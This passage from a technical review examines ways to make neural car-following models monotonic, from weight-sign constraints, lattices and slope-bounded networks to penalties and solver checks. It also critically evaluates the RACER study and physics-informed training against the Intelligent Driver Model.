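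Koklev associates large losses in predictive performance with small datasets and many constraints. The number of constraints may matter more than the size of the dataset. The smallest dataset, with 700 training examples and four constrained inputs, showed no clear loss, although a modest one could easily have gone undetected with only 300 test examples.

### Networks with non-negative weights

Each neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. If no weight is negative and no activation function decreases as its input rises, the network's output cannot fall when an input rises. This positive-weight construction, described in the first section, applies the same constraint to every input.

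A small change makes the network monotonic in only some of its inputs. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a design by Runje and Shankaranarayana that sets the sign for each input in the first layer. In a car-following model, the first-layer weights would be non-negative for the gap, non-positive for the car's own speed and unrestricted for the lane. All later weights would be non-negative. Training has to keep the weights within these limits. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) resets negative weights to zero, or to small numbers near zero, after each update. Other implementations train an unrestricted number and use its absolute value or square as the weight.

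The guarantee covers every input and adds almost no computing. How much flexibility the network loses depends on its activation function, and ReLU, the most popular one, is a poor choice here. ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope never decreases from left to right, which makes it convex. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights and applying ReLU again always gives another convex function, so a network built this way can represent only convex functions, whatever its size.

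This is a serious defect for car-following. Suppose a driver brakes at 2 m/s² at a gap of 10 m and holds a steady speed at 30 m, with the same speeds in both cases. The average slope between those points is 0.1 m/s² per metre, so a convex function must rise at least that steeply beyond 30 m. At 110 m it would predict an acceleration of at least 8 m/s², more than most cars can deliver. Real drivers respond less to each extra metre as the gap grows. Reversing the sign of the output gives only concave functions, which would suit this curve but not an S-shaped one.

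Activations that level off at both ends, such as the sigmoid, remove the restriction but make training difficult. A sigmoid's output is always positive, so with non-negative weights the sums in the next layer tend to become large and land on the flat part of the next sigmoid, where changing a weight barely changes the output. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) measured the average gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, in networks with ten hidden layers. It was 0.00099 with sigmoids and 3,311 with ReLU and non-negative weights, and both extremes make training hard.

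### What the 2025 theorem adds

Until recently, the main evidence that networks with non-negative weights can still be flexible applied to threshold activations, which jump from 0 to 1 and have no useful gradient. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) showed that four layers of these activations with non-negative weights can approximate any monotonic function, but that restricting the weights this way can greatly increase the number of neurons needed.

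Sartor and colleagues extended the four-layer result to activations that level off on only one side, as long as the side alternates from layer to layer. ReLU, max(0, x), is flat on the left. Its mirror image, min(0, x), is flat on the right. Combining them gives, for example,

max(0, 1 + min(0, (gap − 30)/20))

which is 0 up to a gap of 10 m, rises steadily to 1 at 30 m and stays there. ReLU alone could not produce that levelling-off. The paper also proves that plain ReLU works if all the weights are non-positive and the number of layers is even, because the paired sign reversals have the same effect as alternating the activations.

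Their practical version lets training choose. Each layer computes

output = W⁺ σ(x) + W⁻ σ(−x) + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, σ is the activation and b is a constant. The first term rises with x because a positive weight multiplies a rising function. In the second, a negative weight multiplies a falling function, so it rises too. The weights can therefore take any sign without breaking the constraint. In the ten-layer test, the average gradient was a manageable 1.26.

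The theorem removes an objection to constrained networks, but it gives little indication of how well one will fit driving data. It guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The network in the proof has four layers but can be extremely wide, with a first-layer neuron for each pair of data points. The theorem also assumes that the function is monotonic in every input, whereas a driving model usually has some unconstrained inputs. On five standard datasets, none about driving behaviour, the new layer matched or beat eight other monotonic methods, mostly by small margins.

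### Lattices

A lattice is a lookup table with interpolation. The designer picks a few values of each input, training finds an output for every combination, and the model interpolates between those outputs. A minimal table for acceleration, in m/s², could look like this.

| | Closing speed 0 m/s | Closing speed 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Gap 10 m | −1 | −5 |
| Gap 50 m | 1 | −1 |

A gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s lie halfway along both sides of the table, so the model returns the average of the four entries, −1.5 m/s². To ensure that acceleration never falls as the gap grows, training only has to keep each entry in the lower row at least as high as the one above it. Interpolation preserves this order, so the guarantee holds everywhere within the table. It also holds for points outside the table if the model moves them to the nearest edge. The entries need no such ordering along inputs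 whose effect is allowed to go in either direction.

A lattice with two values per input needs 2^D entries for D inputs, which is 8 for three inputs and over a million for twenty. Deep lattice networks avoid this growth by combining many small lattices, but they can still be slow to train. When Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019) trained them on airline sales data in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*, raising the number of inputs per lattice from four to five increased training time from 1,451 to 7,770 seconds, with no gain in AUROC.

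### A slope limit plus a straight line

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, took another route, for a system that selects particle collisions to record at CERN. They start with a network g whose steepness has a known limit λ. When the inputs change, the output of g can change by at most λ times the sum of the absolute changes. A network with such a limit is called Lipschitz-bounded. They then add a straight line for every input that should be increasing:

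f = g + λ × (sum of those inputs)

If one of these inputs rises by h while the others stay fixed, g falls by at most λh and the straight line rises by exactly λh, so their sum, f, cannot fall. For an input that should never raise the output, the designer subtracts the line instead.

Training enforces the limit by scaling down each layer's weights so that the layers together cannot exceed λ. This takes little computing, and the guarantee covers all inputs. However, it makes the model less flexible, because f can rise by no more than 2λh. With λ at 0.1 m/s² per metre, acceleration could change by at most 0.2 m/s² for each metre of gap, which may be too little at very short gaps. Because gap and speed have different units, the designer should rescale each input to give it a suitable limit.

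Whether the network can also represent a driver who doesn't respond at all depends partly on how the limit on g's slope measures changes in the inputs. For f to be level in an input, g must fall at its full permitted slope, −λ, to cancel the line. On an open road with the leader far ahead, acceleration should be level in both the gap and the leader's speed, so g needs the full slope in both at once. A limit based on the sum of absolute changes in the inputs allows this. The more common limit, based on straight-line distance, doesn't, because a full slope in one input leaves none for the other.

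The second detail is the activation function. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so it leaves some of the permitted slope unused. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) instead uses GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values and is never flat. With suitable weight scaling, these networks can approximate any monotonic function that stays within the slope limit.

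### Penalties on wrong-signed slopes

The methods so far restrict the model's structure. A soft constraint in the training loss does not, so it works with any network whose slopes training can calculate. The version by Gupta and colleagues is

penalty = sum over training examples of max(0, −S)

where S is the sum of the model's slopes in all the inputs that should be increasing.

Adding the slopes before checking the sign can hide a wrong response. If a car-following model had a slope of −0.1 with respect to the gap and +0.3 with respect to the leader's relative speed, S would be +0.2 and the penalty would be zero, even though the response to the gap is wrong. Penalising each slope separately, as Li and colleagues do for the rational driving constraints, avoids this.

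Gupta and colleagues then varied one input across its whole range, held the others fixed, and checked whether predictions ever moved the wrong way. The penalised network passed this test for 85.6% of census records when education level varied, and for 98.5% of airline records when price varied. Deep lattice networks passed for every record in both datasets. Compared with them, the penalised network was slightly less accurate on the census data (AUROC 0.908 against 0.917) and slightly more accurate on the airline data (0.722 against 0.708). It trained about 17 times faster on the census data and six times faster on the airline data.

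One record in seven is a high failure rate if the rule matters for safety. Like any soft constraint, the penalty acts only at sampled points. Adding random points from the whole range of inputs covers rare states better, but the penalty still doesn't act between those points. Its weight also needs tuning, because Gupta and colleagues found that too much weight flattened the response.

### Checking a trained network with a solver

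A solver can provide a guarantee for such a network. Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on or off, and for any given on-off pattern the output is a linear function of the inputs. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses this to write the search for a violation as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, a variable that is either 0 or 1 represents the state of each neuron. The solver looks for a point in the permitted range of inputs where the output falls as, say, the gap grows. If it proves that no such point exists, the network is monotonic in the gap throughout that range.

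If the check fails, the designer increases the penalty, retrains the network and checks it again. This method constrains the network less than restricting its weights does, but the number of on-off patterns can double with every neuron, and Nolte and colleagues say the computation required may be prohibitive. The result applies only to the weights the solver checked, so any further training requires a new check.

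An alternative is to use a solver while the model is running to find violations of monotonicity and correct the predictions. This guarantees monotonicity without retraining, but it needs solver queries for each constrained input at every prediction. Those queries would be hard to fit into the 0.1 s steps of a traffic simulation, especially one with thousands of cars.

### When one input depends on another

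All these methods constrain the model's response to one input while the others stay fixed, which is a problem when some inputs are calculated from others. Suppose a model receives the gap, the closing speed Δv and the TTC, and a constraint requires acceleration to increase with the gap. Since TTC is the gap divided by Δv, the gap can't change while the other two stay the same. The constraint therefore doesn't determine how the model responds to a real change in the gap, which also changes Δv, TTC or both.

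The chain rule gives that response. When the gap is closing,

total slope in gap = slope in the gap input + (slope in the TTC input) × 1/Δv

In the running example, with a closing speed of 5 m/s, suppose acceleration has a slope of +0.05 in the gap input and −0.4 in the TTC input. If the gap grows from 30 to 40 m, TTC rises from 6 to 8 s. The gap input adds 0.5 m/s² and the TTC input removes 0.8 m/s², so acceleration falls by 0.3 m/s². This is the wrong direction for a larger gap, even though the model satisfies its constraint.

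Constraining acceleration to increase with TTC as well solves the problem, because both terms are then positive or zero. More generally, every input that rises with the gap needs an increasing constraint, and every input that falls with it needs a decreasing one. Tan makes the same argument for any chain of monotonic steps. The argument doesn't require slopes, so it also applies to trees.

| Derived input | As the gap grows | Constraint on acceleration |
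|---|---|---|
| Time headway | Rises | Increasing |
| TTC, with a cap on every value | Rises or stays level | Increasing |
| DRAC, zero unless the gap is closing | Falls or stays level | Decreasing |
| Inverse TTC, with negative closing speeds set to zero | Falls or stays level | Decreasing |
| Inverse TTC with its sign | Falls if closing, rises if opening | Neither works throughout |

The last row is a reason to set negative closing speeds to zero when using inverse TTC in a monotonic model. If the model also receives the original closing speed, it can still distinguish a leader that pulls away from one that keeps pace.

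These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the right slope in one input can outweigh a wrong slope in another. Requiring every term to have the right sign makes the model somewhat less flexible, but the guarantee is easy to enforce.

Kitouni and colleagues warn that their method gives unwanted results if one input is always the negative of another and the output is constrained to increase with both. A driving dataset could easily contain such a pair, because sign conventions for relative speed differ.

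### Models with a memory

Many driving models take the last few seconds of data as input, so the current gap may enter twice, once as the latest item in the history and once as a separate input. In a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory at each time step, the gap may reach the output both through the memory and directly. The total slope of the output with respect to the gap is the sum over all these routes, so constraining only one of them does not guarantee a response in the right direction.

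Tan built a recurrent model for credit risk whose output never falls when any value in its input history rises and the others stay the same. Its memory holds two numbers, a sum in which older values gradually fade and the highest value so far. Raising an input never lowers either number, and the output never falls when they rise. In tests on artificial data, the model never violated this constraint, while networks trained with a penalty did.

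That rule suits a borrower's debts but not a follower's past gaps. A follower that is 30 m behind its leader now and was 40 m behind a second ago is closing at 10 m/s, so it should accelerate less than one that has been 30 m behind all along. For a given current gap, then, acceleration should fall as the past gap grows. A network whose predicted acceleration had to rise with every past gap couldn't learn this from the history.

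Constraining only the current gap is also wrong, because the comparison then changes the closing speed greatly as well as the gap. If the model records gaps every 0.1 s and the past ones stay fixed, adding a metre to the current gap means the leader pulled away 10 m/s faster during the last step.

It makes more sense to compare the same manoeuvre with an extra metre between the cars throughout. By the chain rule, the model's response to that change is the sum of its slopes in all the gaps, past and present, and this sum should not be negative. Ordinary constraints apply to single inputs rather than sums, so the designer supplies the current gap once and replaces each past gap with its difference from the current one. An extra metre throughout leaves these differences unchanged, so it is enough to constrain the current gap and any quantities derived from it, such as TTC.

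The same comparison can test any trained model, by adding a metre to every gap in a recorded situation, recalculating the derived inputs and checking which way the prediction moves. This test covers only the situations tried, but it would expose the error in the TTC example, which varying one input at a time would miss.

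## Do monotonic constraints improve car-following models?

Monotonic constraints might improve car-following models, but the evidence is limited. In the best-known test, Li and colleagues trained a network called RACER with the three rational driving constraints, and it had lower errors than the three models they compared it with. But the experiment was small and doesn't show that the constraints caused the improvement.

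### Where the three rules come from

Li and colleagues take the constraints from Wilson and Ward (2010), in *Car-following models*, a review of fifty years of stability analysis. In a companion paper, Ward and Wilson (2011), in *Criteria for convective versus absolute string instability in car-following models*, start with a line of identical cars at equal speeds and spacings, so that nobody accelerates, and then disturb it slightly. For small disturbances, any smooth car-following model reduces to

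change in acceleration = A × (change in gap) + B × (change in relative speed) + C × (change in own speed)

where relative speed is the leader's speed minus the follower's. The three rules are A ≥ 0, B ≥ 0 and C ≤ 0.

The rule for the gap follows from stability. If the leader holds its speed and the gap is y metres too long, then

y″ + (B − C) y′ + A y = 0

which is also the equation for a weight on a spring. A is the stiffness of the spring and B − C is the friction. If A were negative, the error would grow and the gap would never return to normal.

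The rule for own speed follows from drivers leaving longer gaps at higher speeds. A longer gap by itself would make the follower accelerate. For the follower to hold a steady, higher speed at that gap, the higher speed must reduce its acceleration by the same amount, so C is negative.

The rule for relative speed is based on the observation that drivers brake when they close in on the car ahead. Stability doesn't require this rule, because the friction stays positive as long as B is greater than C.

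This reasoning covers only small departures from steady following. RACER extends the rules to every training example, which is plausible but goes beyond the derivation.

### What the signs don't guarantee

One of RACER's competitors is a linear equation called OVRV (optimal velocity with relative velocity):

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − η − τ × own speed) + k₂ × relative speed

Li and colleagues fitted the equation to a car with adaptive cruise control, set to its shortest following distance, and obtained k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.236, τ = 0.796 s and η = 13.8 m. In the running example, with a 30 m gap, the follower at 20 m/s and the leader at 15 m/s, the equation gives a deceleration of 1.17 m/s².

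The model's slopes are the same in every situation (A = 0.052, B = 0.236 and C = −0.052 × 0.796 = −0.041), so it satisfies all three rules everywhere. When the leader drives at a constant speed, a disturbance to the gap shrinks by half about every 5 s.

In a line of such cars, however, disturbances grow as they pass from car to car. Ward and Wilson show that disturbances fade only if C²/2 − BC − A is positive, and here it is negative. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, found the same problem in all seven car models they tested. In one experiment, seven identical cars followed a leader that slowed by 6 mph. The disturbance grew to 25 mph by the last car, whose cruise control then switched off.

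### How RACER was tested

RACER's training loss is

loss = mean squared acceleration error
+ λ₁ × mean of max(0, slope in own speed)
+ λ₂ × mean of max(0, −slope in gap)
+ λ₃ × mean of max(0, −slope in relative speed)

Li and colleagues don't report the three weights.

The data come from Gunter and colleagues' recordings of one saloon car using adaptive cruise control. The lead car alternated between 55 mph and a lower speed (first 49 mph, later 45 mph), holding each for at least 30 s. Li and colleagues had about ten minutes of driving, sampled ten times per second, which gave just over 6,000 rows. They used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so the test covers about a minute, with perhaps two changes in the lead car's speed.

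The comparison covers RACER, OVRV, a plain network, and a network trained with a physics loss that penalizes differences from OVRV. All three networks have a memory of recent states. The errors below come from closed-loop simulations in which each model follows the recorded leader, and the last three rows show how often each model broke the rules at the minimum-gap setting.

| | RACER | OVRV | Plain network | Physics-loss network |
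|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing error, minimum gap | 0.261 m | 1.47 m | 0.305 m | 0.272 m |
| Spacing error, maximum gap | 0.394 m | 22.761 m | Crash | 2.573 m |
| Acceleration error, minimum gap | 0.204 m/s² | 0.208 m/s² | 0.209 m/s² | 0.207 m/s² |
| Gap rule broken | Never | Never, by its form | About 60% | About 50% |
| Own-speed rule broken | Never | Never, by its form | Never | About 50% |
| Relative-speed rule broken | Never | Never, by its form | Never | Never |

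(The paper is inconsistent about whether the plain network also broke the own-speed rule.)

### What the errors show

At the minimum-gap setting, RACER's spacing error is 1.1 cm lower than the physics-loss network's and 4.4 cm lower than the plain network's. The GPS receivers had an average position error of 24 cm. Some of that error affects every model equally, but Li and colleagues report only one result per model and don't show how much results vary between training runs. Differences of a few centimetres over a minute of driving are therefore weak evidence that RACER is more accurate.

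The acceleration errors are almost identical, probably because they are mostly measurement noise. When Li and colleagues calculated acceleration over 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s, all four errors fell to between 0.099 and 0.115 m/s². RACER's lead in spacing was clearer in that test, with an error of 0.298 m compared with 0.415 m for the physics-loss network and 0.559 m for the plain one.

The maximum-gap setting provides the best evidence for RACER. The plain network's predictions matched the recorded accelerations well, but the simulated car crashed when the network controlled it. With RACER in control, the car's spacing stayed within 0.4 m of the recorded spacing on average.

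The other two results at this setting are harder to trust. Gunter and colleagues fitted OVRV, with a delay added, to the same car and got a spacing error of 2.4 m in the same type of test, about a tenth of the 22.8 m that Li and colleagues report. One reason may be that Gunter and colleagues chose parameters that made the simulated speeds match the recording, whereas Li and colleagues minimised the error in acceleration at each moment.

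Calibration can hardly explain the whole difference, though, because at 55 mph the two sets of parameters imply steady gaps only 5 m apart (about 61 and 56 m). Li and colleagues note that their equation performed particularly badly at the start of the simulation, so a poor starting state may be the cause. The physics-loss network learned partly from this equation, which may account for some of its 2.6 m error.

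OVRV also shows that a model can have the right signs and still be inaccurate. It satisfies all three rules perfectly but has the largest spacing error of any model that finished the test. The plain network broke the gap rule at most test points, yet its spacing error at the minimum-gap setting was about a fifth of OVRV's.

It is also unclear how much of RACER's advantage comes from the constraints. Li and colleagues partly credit the network's design, which has a separate input for the current state, but they do not make clear how much of that design the plain network shares. They do not report training RACER with all three weights set to zero, which would have settled this.

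### Is the constraint hard?

RACER's constraint is soft because it consists of penalties in the training loss, although Li and colleagues call it hard and describe RACER's safety guarantee as complete. They criticise the physics loss because it "cannot guarantee" compliance, but their own penalties cannot guarantee it either.

The zero violation rate was measured on about 600 test points from ordinary following, each almost identical to the one 0.1 s before it. It provides no evidence about how the model behaves at a gap of 5 m or when the leader brakes hard. Li and colleagues do warn that their errors are best-case figures from controlled conditions.

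The count of zero violations is also incomplete. RACER has one input for the recent sequence of states and another for the current state, and Li and colleagues calculate the slopes only through the current-state input. Their description of the network implies that the current state is also the last item in the sequence. If so, the gap affects the output through both inputs, but the penalty covers only one. As the previous section explained, constraining one route isn't enough, because the network could still respond in the wrong direction overall without being counted as a violation.

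The rates for the other networks need similar caution. Gunter and colleagues estimated that this car responds to the gap with a delay of 0.95 s at one setting and 0.99 s at the other. If a network already has the last second of driving as input, the current gap should have almost no effect. When the true slope is close to zero, small random errors will give a network's estimate the wrong sign about half the time, which may explain much of the 50% to 60%.

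For an equation, calculus can establish the signs across whole ranges of inputs. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) does this separately for each driving regime of a new car-following model. (Slopes within each regime don't rule out a jump in the wrong direction at the boundary between two of them.)

Networks can also have a true hard constraint. *Physics-Constrained Neural ODEs for Learning Traffic Dynamics and Trajectories* builds one for the relation between traffic density and speed. It rescales a monotonic network using the network's own values for an empty road and a complete jam, so speed is correct at both extremes and never rises with density. According to the paper, such a constraint is useful because several different relations can reproduce the same recorded entry and exit times, and the data can't be used to tell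 which is right. Ten minutes of car-following data probably also fit several models, and the sign constraints rule some of them out.

### Why matching an equation doesn't fix the slopes

A physics loss compares accelerations, so it doesn't directly limit the slopes. Suppose a network learned to follow OVRV with a small ripple, where s is the gap in metres:

network = OVRV + 0.05 sin(20s)

The network's acceleration never differs from OVRV's by more than 0.05 m/s², about a quarter of the acceleration errors at the minimum-gap setting. But the slope of the ripple is 20 × 0.05 × cos(20s) = cos(20s), which ranges from −1 to 1. OVRV's slope in the gap is only 0.052, so the network's slope is negative at about 48% of gaps. A network could therefore match the equation very closely and still break the gap rule about as often as the physics-loss network did.

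This ripple repeats every 31 cm, which is an extreme case, but one that repeated every 3.1 m would still break the rule at about a third of gaps.

The example also shows that a high violation rate can be fairly harmless. If the gap grows by 2 m, OVRV adds 0.104 m/s² and the ripple can remove at most 0.1 m/s², so acceleration still rises. The rates that Li and colleagues report don't measure how large the violations are. The test at the end of the previous section, which adds a metre to every gap, would be more informative if it also measured how much the acceleration changes.

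Penalising wrong-signed slopes also discourages ripples in the model's response. RACER's advantage might therefore come partly from a smoother response, which other forms of smoothing could provide without using any knowledge of driving. Li and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

### Evidence from human driving

Human drivers seem to follow the three rules on average. Abassi and colleagues imposed no signs when they searched for a formula to fit their recordings of Californian freeways, and the two-term law they found was

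acceleration = −0.468 + 1.266 tanh(relative speed) + 0.194 × gap / own speed

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and levels off at both ends. In this law, acceleration rises with relative speed and the gap, and falls with the car's own speed, as the rules require. But the law leaves most of the variance in acceleration unexplained. The unexplained part includes measurement noise and differences between drivers, and it is large enough that it could also include many exceptions to the rules.

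No published study has tested RACER itself on human driving. Li and colleagues acknowledged this in their 2023 workshop paper and still left it to future research in the 2025 journal version. No independent group seems to have repeated their experiment.

The closest test on human data is in *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*. For each of 10,000 invented situations, the researchers asked a large language model five times what acceleration a driver would choose and kept the most common answer. They trained two versions of a small network on these answers, one with a penalty on wrong-signed slopes and one without. They then simulated both versions following recorded lead vehicles from two American freeways and a set of German motorways.

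The penalty reduced the average spacing error from 6.29 to 5.83 m, or about 7%. The model had no collisions with or without the penalty, so the penalty didn't prevent any.

The penalty also raised the network's error in reproducing the language model's answers from 21% to 30%, probably because some of those answers were wrong and the penalty corrected them. In one example, the language model miscalculated TTC and recommended braking at 5 m/s², when its other four answers were to accelerate gently. Data from real drivers wouldn't contain such mistakes, so a network trained on it might benefit less from the penalty, but the experiment didn't test this.

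The study also doesn't fully test the three rules, because the researchers' search for the best penalty settings gave the own-speed rule a weight of zero, leaving only the other two active. The penalised network also amplified disturbances along a line of cars, as OVRV does. A separate penalty based on the string-stability condition stopped this amplification and lowered the spacing error further, to 5.59 m.

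### When drivers break the rules

The rules apply when everything else is equal. Drivers often respond to things the model doesn't receive as inputs, and their recorded behavior then appears to break the rules.

Reaction time is the simplest case. A driver who brakes because the leader slowed down may still be braking a second later, when the leader is already pulling away. The recording then pairs a positive relative speed with a negative acceleration, and a network given only the current state can learn the wrong sign for the effect of relative speed. A monotonic constraint prevents that error, but the network still needs recent history to model the delay.

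Anticipation has a similar effect. A driver who sees brake lights two cars ahead may slow down while the gap to the nearest car is still normal. *Mechanisms for spatio-temporal pattern formation in highway traffic models* (Wilson, 2008) extends the car-following equation to several vehicles ahead, with separate terms for the distance and relative speed of each. The same sign rules can then apply to every vehicle the driver is watching.

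Drivers also respond to the car behind. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Nonlocal Flow Modeling of Connected Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports a simulator experiment in which people sped up when the car behind accelerated towards them, but didn't slow down when it decelerated. A model that receives only the leader's motion can't explain why these drivers sped up.

Lane changes cause larger departures. *A formulation of the relaxation phenomenon for lane changing dynamics* (Keane and Gao, 2019) explains that drivers accept unusually short gaps when they change lanes and then let them grow gradually. Ordinary car-following models brake too hard in this situation. More than half of the vehicles in the paper's freeway data (1,101 of 2,033) changed lanes or had a leader that did.

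Their solution changes the gap that the model receives:

adjusted gap = real gap + r × (old gap − new gap)

The old and new gaps are those at the moment of the lane change, and r falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a period such as 15 s. The same adjustment applies to the leader's speed. Suppose a car cuts in 13 m ahead of a driver who had a 30 m gap. The model still receives 30 m at first, so it doesn't brake sharply. After 7.5 s it receives the real gap plus 8.5 m. The correction doesn't depend on the current gap, so a model that satisfies the gap rule still satisfies it after the adjustment.

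The correction reduces safety because the model temporarily behaves as if it had more room than it does. Keane and Gao found that this occasionally caused collisions when the new leader slowed suddenly, so they reduce the correction when a measure similar to TTC falls below 1.5 s.

Drivers preparing to change lanes are harder to model because the inputs may not show their intention. Suppose that, at equal speeds, recorded drivers 15 m behind a leader accelerate at 0.3 m/s² on average because many are about to overtake, while those 30 m behind hold their speed. An unconstrained network can learn both responses. A monotonic one can't predict more acceleration at 15 m than at 30 m, so with equal numbers of examples its best fit is 0.15 m/s² for both. After 3 s, it places the average close follower about 0.7 m too far back.

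That is a loss for a predictor, though an input such as the turn signal or the car's sideways position could reduce it. For a planner, the constraint is useful in the same situation, because without it an automated car that learned from these recordings might speed up 15 m behind another vehicle even when it was not about to overtake.

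## Does training against a car-following equation help?

Training a network against a car-following equation can help when recordings are scarce and the equation describes drivers fairly well. It adds little when there is plenty of data, and a poor equation can pull the network's predictions away from what drivers do.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

Most of the experiments use the Intelligent Driver Model:

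acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / gap)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the follower's speed, Δv is the closing speed and s* is the gap the driver would like to have. Mo, Shi and Di (2020), in *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Car-Following Models*, simulated drivers with these parameters:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Desired speed on an empty road | 30 m/s |
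| T | Desired time headway | 1.5 s |
| s₀ | Minimum gap in congested traffic | 2 m |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable deceleration | 1.63 m/s² |

The first term in the bracket, 1, represents full acceleration. The second term reduces acceleration as the car approaches its desired speed, and the third reduces it as the gap shrinks relative to s*.

In the running example, s₀ + vT is 32 m and the closing speed adds 45.8 m, so s* is 77.8 m, while the real gap is 30 m. The acceleration is therefore 0.73 × (1 − 0.20 − 6.73) = −4.3 m/s², which is about ten times the braking needed to avoid a collision (0.42 m/s²).

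The braking is so hard partly because 30 m is already too close. Even if the leader also drove at 20 m/s, a car obeying the equation would settle at a gap of 35.7 m. The closing term also makes the braking more cautious, because it contains v × Δv, whereas the braking needed depends on Δv². The two are equal only when the leader is stationary. According to *Dynamics-matched Physical Reservoir Computing for Undersensed Traffic Prediction* (2026), the model's braking stays within the comfortable value b except in dangerous situations, such as when a car cuts in too closely. The example resembles a cut-in, because a car that had obeyed the equation all along would have started to slow down at a gap of about 87 m.

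The formula goes wrong when the leader pulls away quickly. If the leader in the example drove at 30 m/s, s* would be −59.7 m. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the follower would brake at 2.3 m/s² even though the leader is pulling away. *Physics-Informed Koopman Learning for Data-Efficient System Identification of Automated Vehicle Dynamics* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting the sum of the two speed-dependent terms of s* to zero whenever it would be negative. With this limit, the follower would accelerate at 0.58 m/s². Mo and colleagues print the formula without the limit, so a network trained against it could learn the error.

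### A loss with two terms

Mo and colleagues train a network with this physics loss:

loss = α × (mean squared error against recorded accelerations) + (1 − α) × (mean squared difference from the equation)

The first term uses recorded states, and the second uses extra states called collocation states, which are combinations of gap, closing speed and own speed that need not appear in any recording. The equation supplies the acceleration for each collocation state. The physics term disappears when α = 1, and the network is trained only to match the equation when α = 0. After training, the network predicts without the equation.

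The extra states give the network some guidance where it has no data. The cost is a bias wherever the equation is wrong. Suppose real drivers in the running example brake at 0.5 m/s², and both terms of the loss include that situation. With α = 0.7, the acceleration that minimises the loss there is

0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × (−4.33) = −1.65 m/s²

which is more than three times as much braking as the drivers use. A thousand more recordings of the same behaviour wouldn't change this result, because both terms are averages. The designer has to raise α as the data grow.

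### Simulated drivers

Mo and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, which they made by simulating following cars with the Intelligent Driver Model and adding noise. They put that model's equation, with its true parameters, into the loss. They trained separate networks for four driving regimes, using between 20 and 1,000 recorded states plus 20 extra states.

Compared with a plain network, the physics loss reduced the mean squared error by 16.8% on average in emergency braking (roughly a 9% drop in RMSE) and by 1.3% in cruising. Cruising is easy to learn without help because the right answer is always zero.

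The best weight on the physics term was high with little data and fell towards zero as the data grew. This fits the argument about bias only loosely, because the equation here was exactly right. A simpler explanation is that the equation no longer helps once the network has enough examples.

These gains are probably overstated. The researchers tried four values of α and, for each amount of data, picked the one with the lowest test error. If the comparison uses those picks, as it seems to, the physics-informed network could hardly do worse than the plain network, because setting α to 1, one of the four values, makes it a plain network. Choosing the best of four could account for an improvement of 1.3%. The experiment also doesn't compare the network with the exact equation, which anyone who had it could use directly.

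### Recorded drivers

The more useful test uses NGSIM, a set of vehicle tracks filmed above American highways. Mo and colleagues trained on between 5 and 100 recorded states from US Highway 101. The calibrated equations used alone had the largest errors, the plain network had smaller ones, and the physics-informed networks had the smallest. The gain from adding physics was largest with the fewest training points. When the researchers repeated the training 50 times with different random samples, the median error was again lower with the physics loss, and the difference shrank as the data grew. Tracks from a second highway, I-80, showed the same pattern.

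The quality of the equation also mattered. The Intelligent Driver Model helped more than the optimal velocity model, a simpler equation that ignores the leader's speed. But in a test that simulated whole trajectories from their starting state, the optimal velocity model helped much more than it had in the one-step test. For the trajectory test, the researchers had calibrated it to whole trajectories instead of single accelerations.

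The data selection probably favours the method. Mo and colleagues fitted both equations to every car-following case, described each case by its eight fitted parameters, and kept the 50 cases closest to the most typical one. One set of parameters can describe 50 similar drivers fairly well. With a normal mix of drivers, a single equation would pull the network towards an average driver, and the benefit would probably be smaller. The paper leaves differences between drivers to future work.

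A hundred states is also very little data. It equals ten seconds of driving at ten readings per second, while the 50 selected cases alone contain about 45,000 readings. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that physics-informed networks "substantially outperform" both equations and plain networks, particularly with sparse data. The highway results support that claim for a network trained on a few dozen points from similar drivers, but not for one trained on a full dataset.

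### Fitting the equation and the network together

In the experiments so far, the researchers either fixed the equation's parameters before training the network or used joint calibration, in which training adjusts the parameters and the network together.

The parameters appear only in the physics term, so training adjusts them to fit the network's current predictions at the extra states. The data influence them only through the network. In effect, the loss now penalises distance from the nearest driver that the equation can describe, rather than from one particular driver, which is a weaker and usually more sensible requirement.

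Joint calibration gave clearly lower errors than calibrating the equation first when the equation was the Intelligent Driver Model, and about the same errors when it was the optimal velocity model. Mo and colleagues suggest that joint calibration produces a more accurate equation.

The parameter estimates are less reliable. On simulated data with a true minimum gap of 2 m, joint calibration estimated the gap at 0.62 m from 20 recorded states and 1.82 m from 400. On the highway data, the estimated maximum acceleration roughly doubled, from 0.21 to 0.43 m/s², as the training set grew from 5 to 100 states, and the estimated desired headway ended at 0.5 s. The paper describes the estimates as realistic, but 0.5 s is a very short desired headway.

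### Learning only a correction

Residual learning keeps the equation in the final model and trains a network to predict what the equation gets wrong:

acceleration = equation + learned correction

| Approach | What training adjusts | What makes the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Physics loss, equation calibrated first | The network | The network alone |
| Physics loss, joint calibration | The network and the equation | The network alone |
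| Residual learning | The correction | The equation plus the correction |

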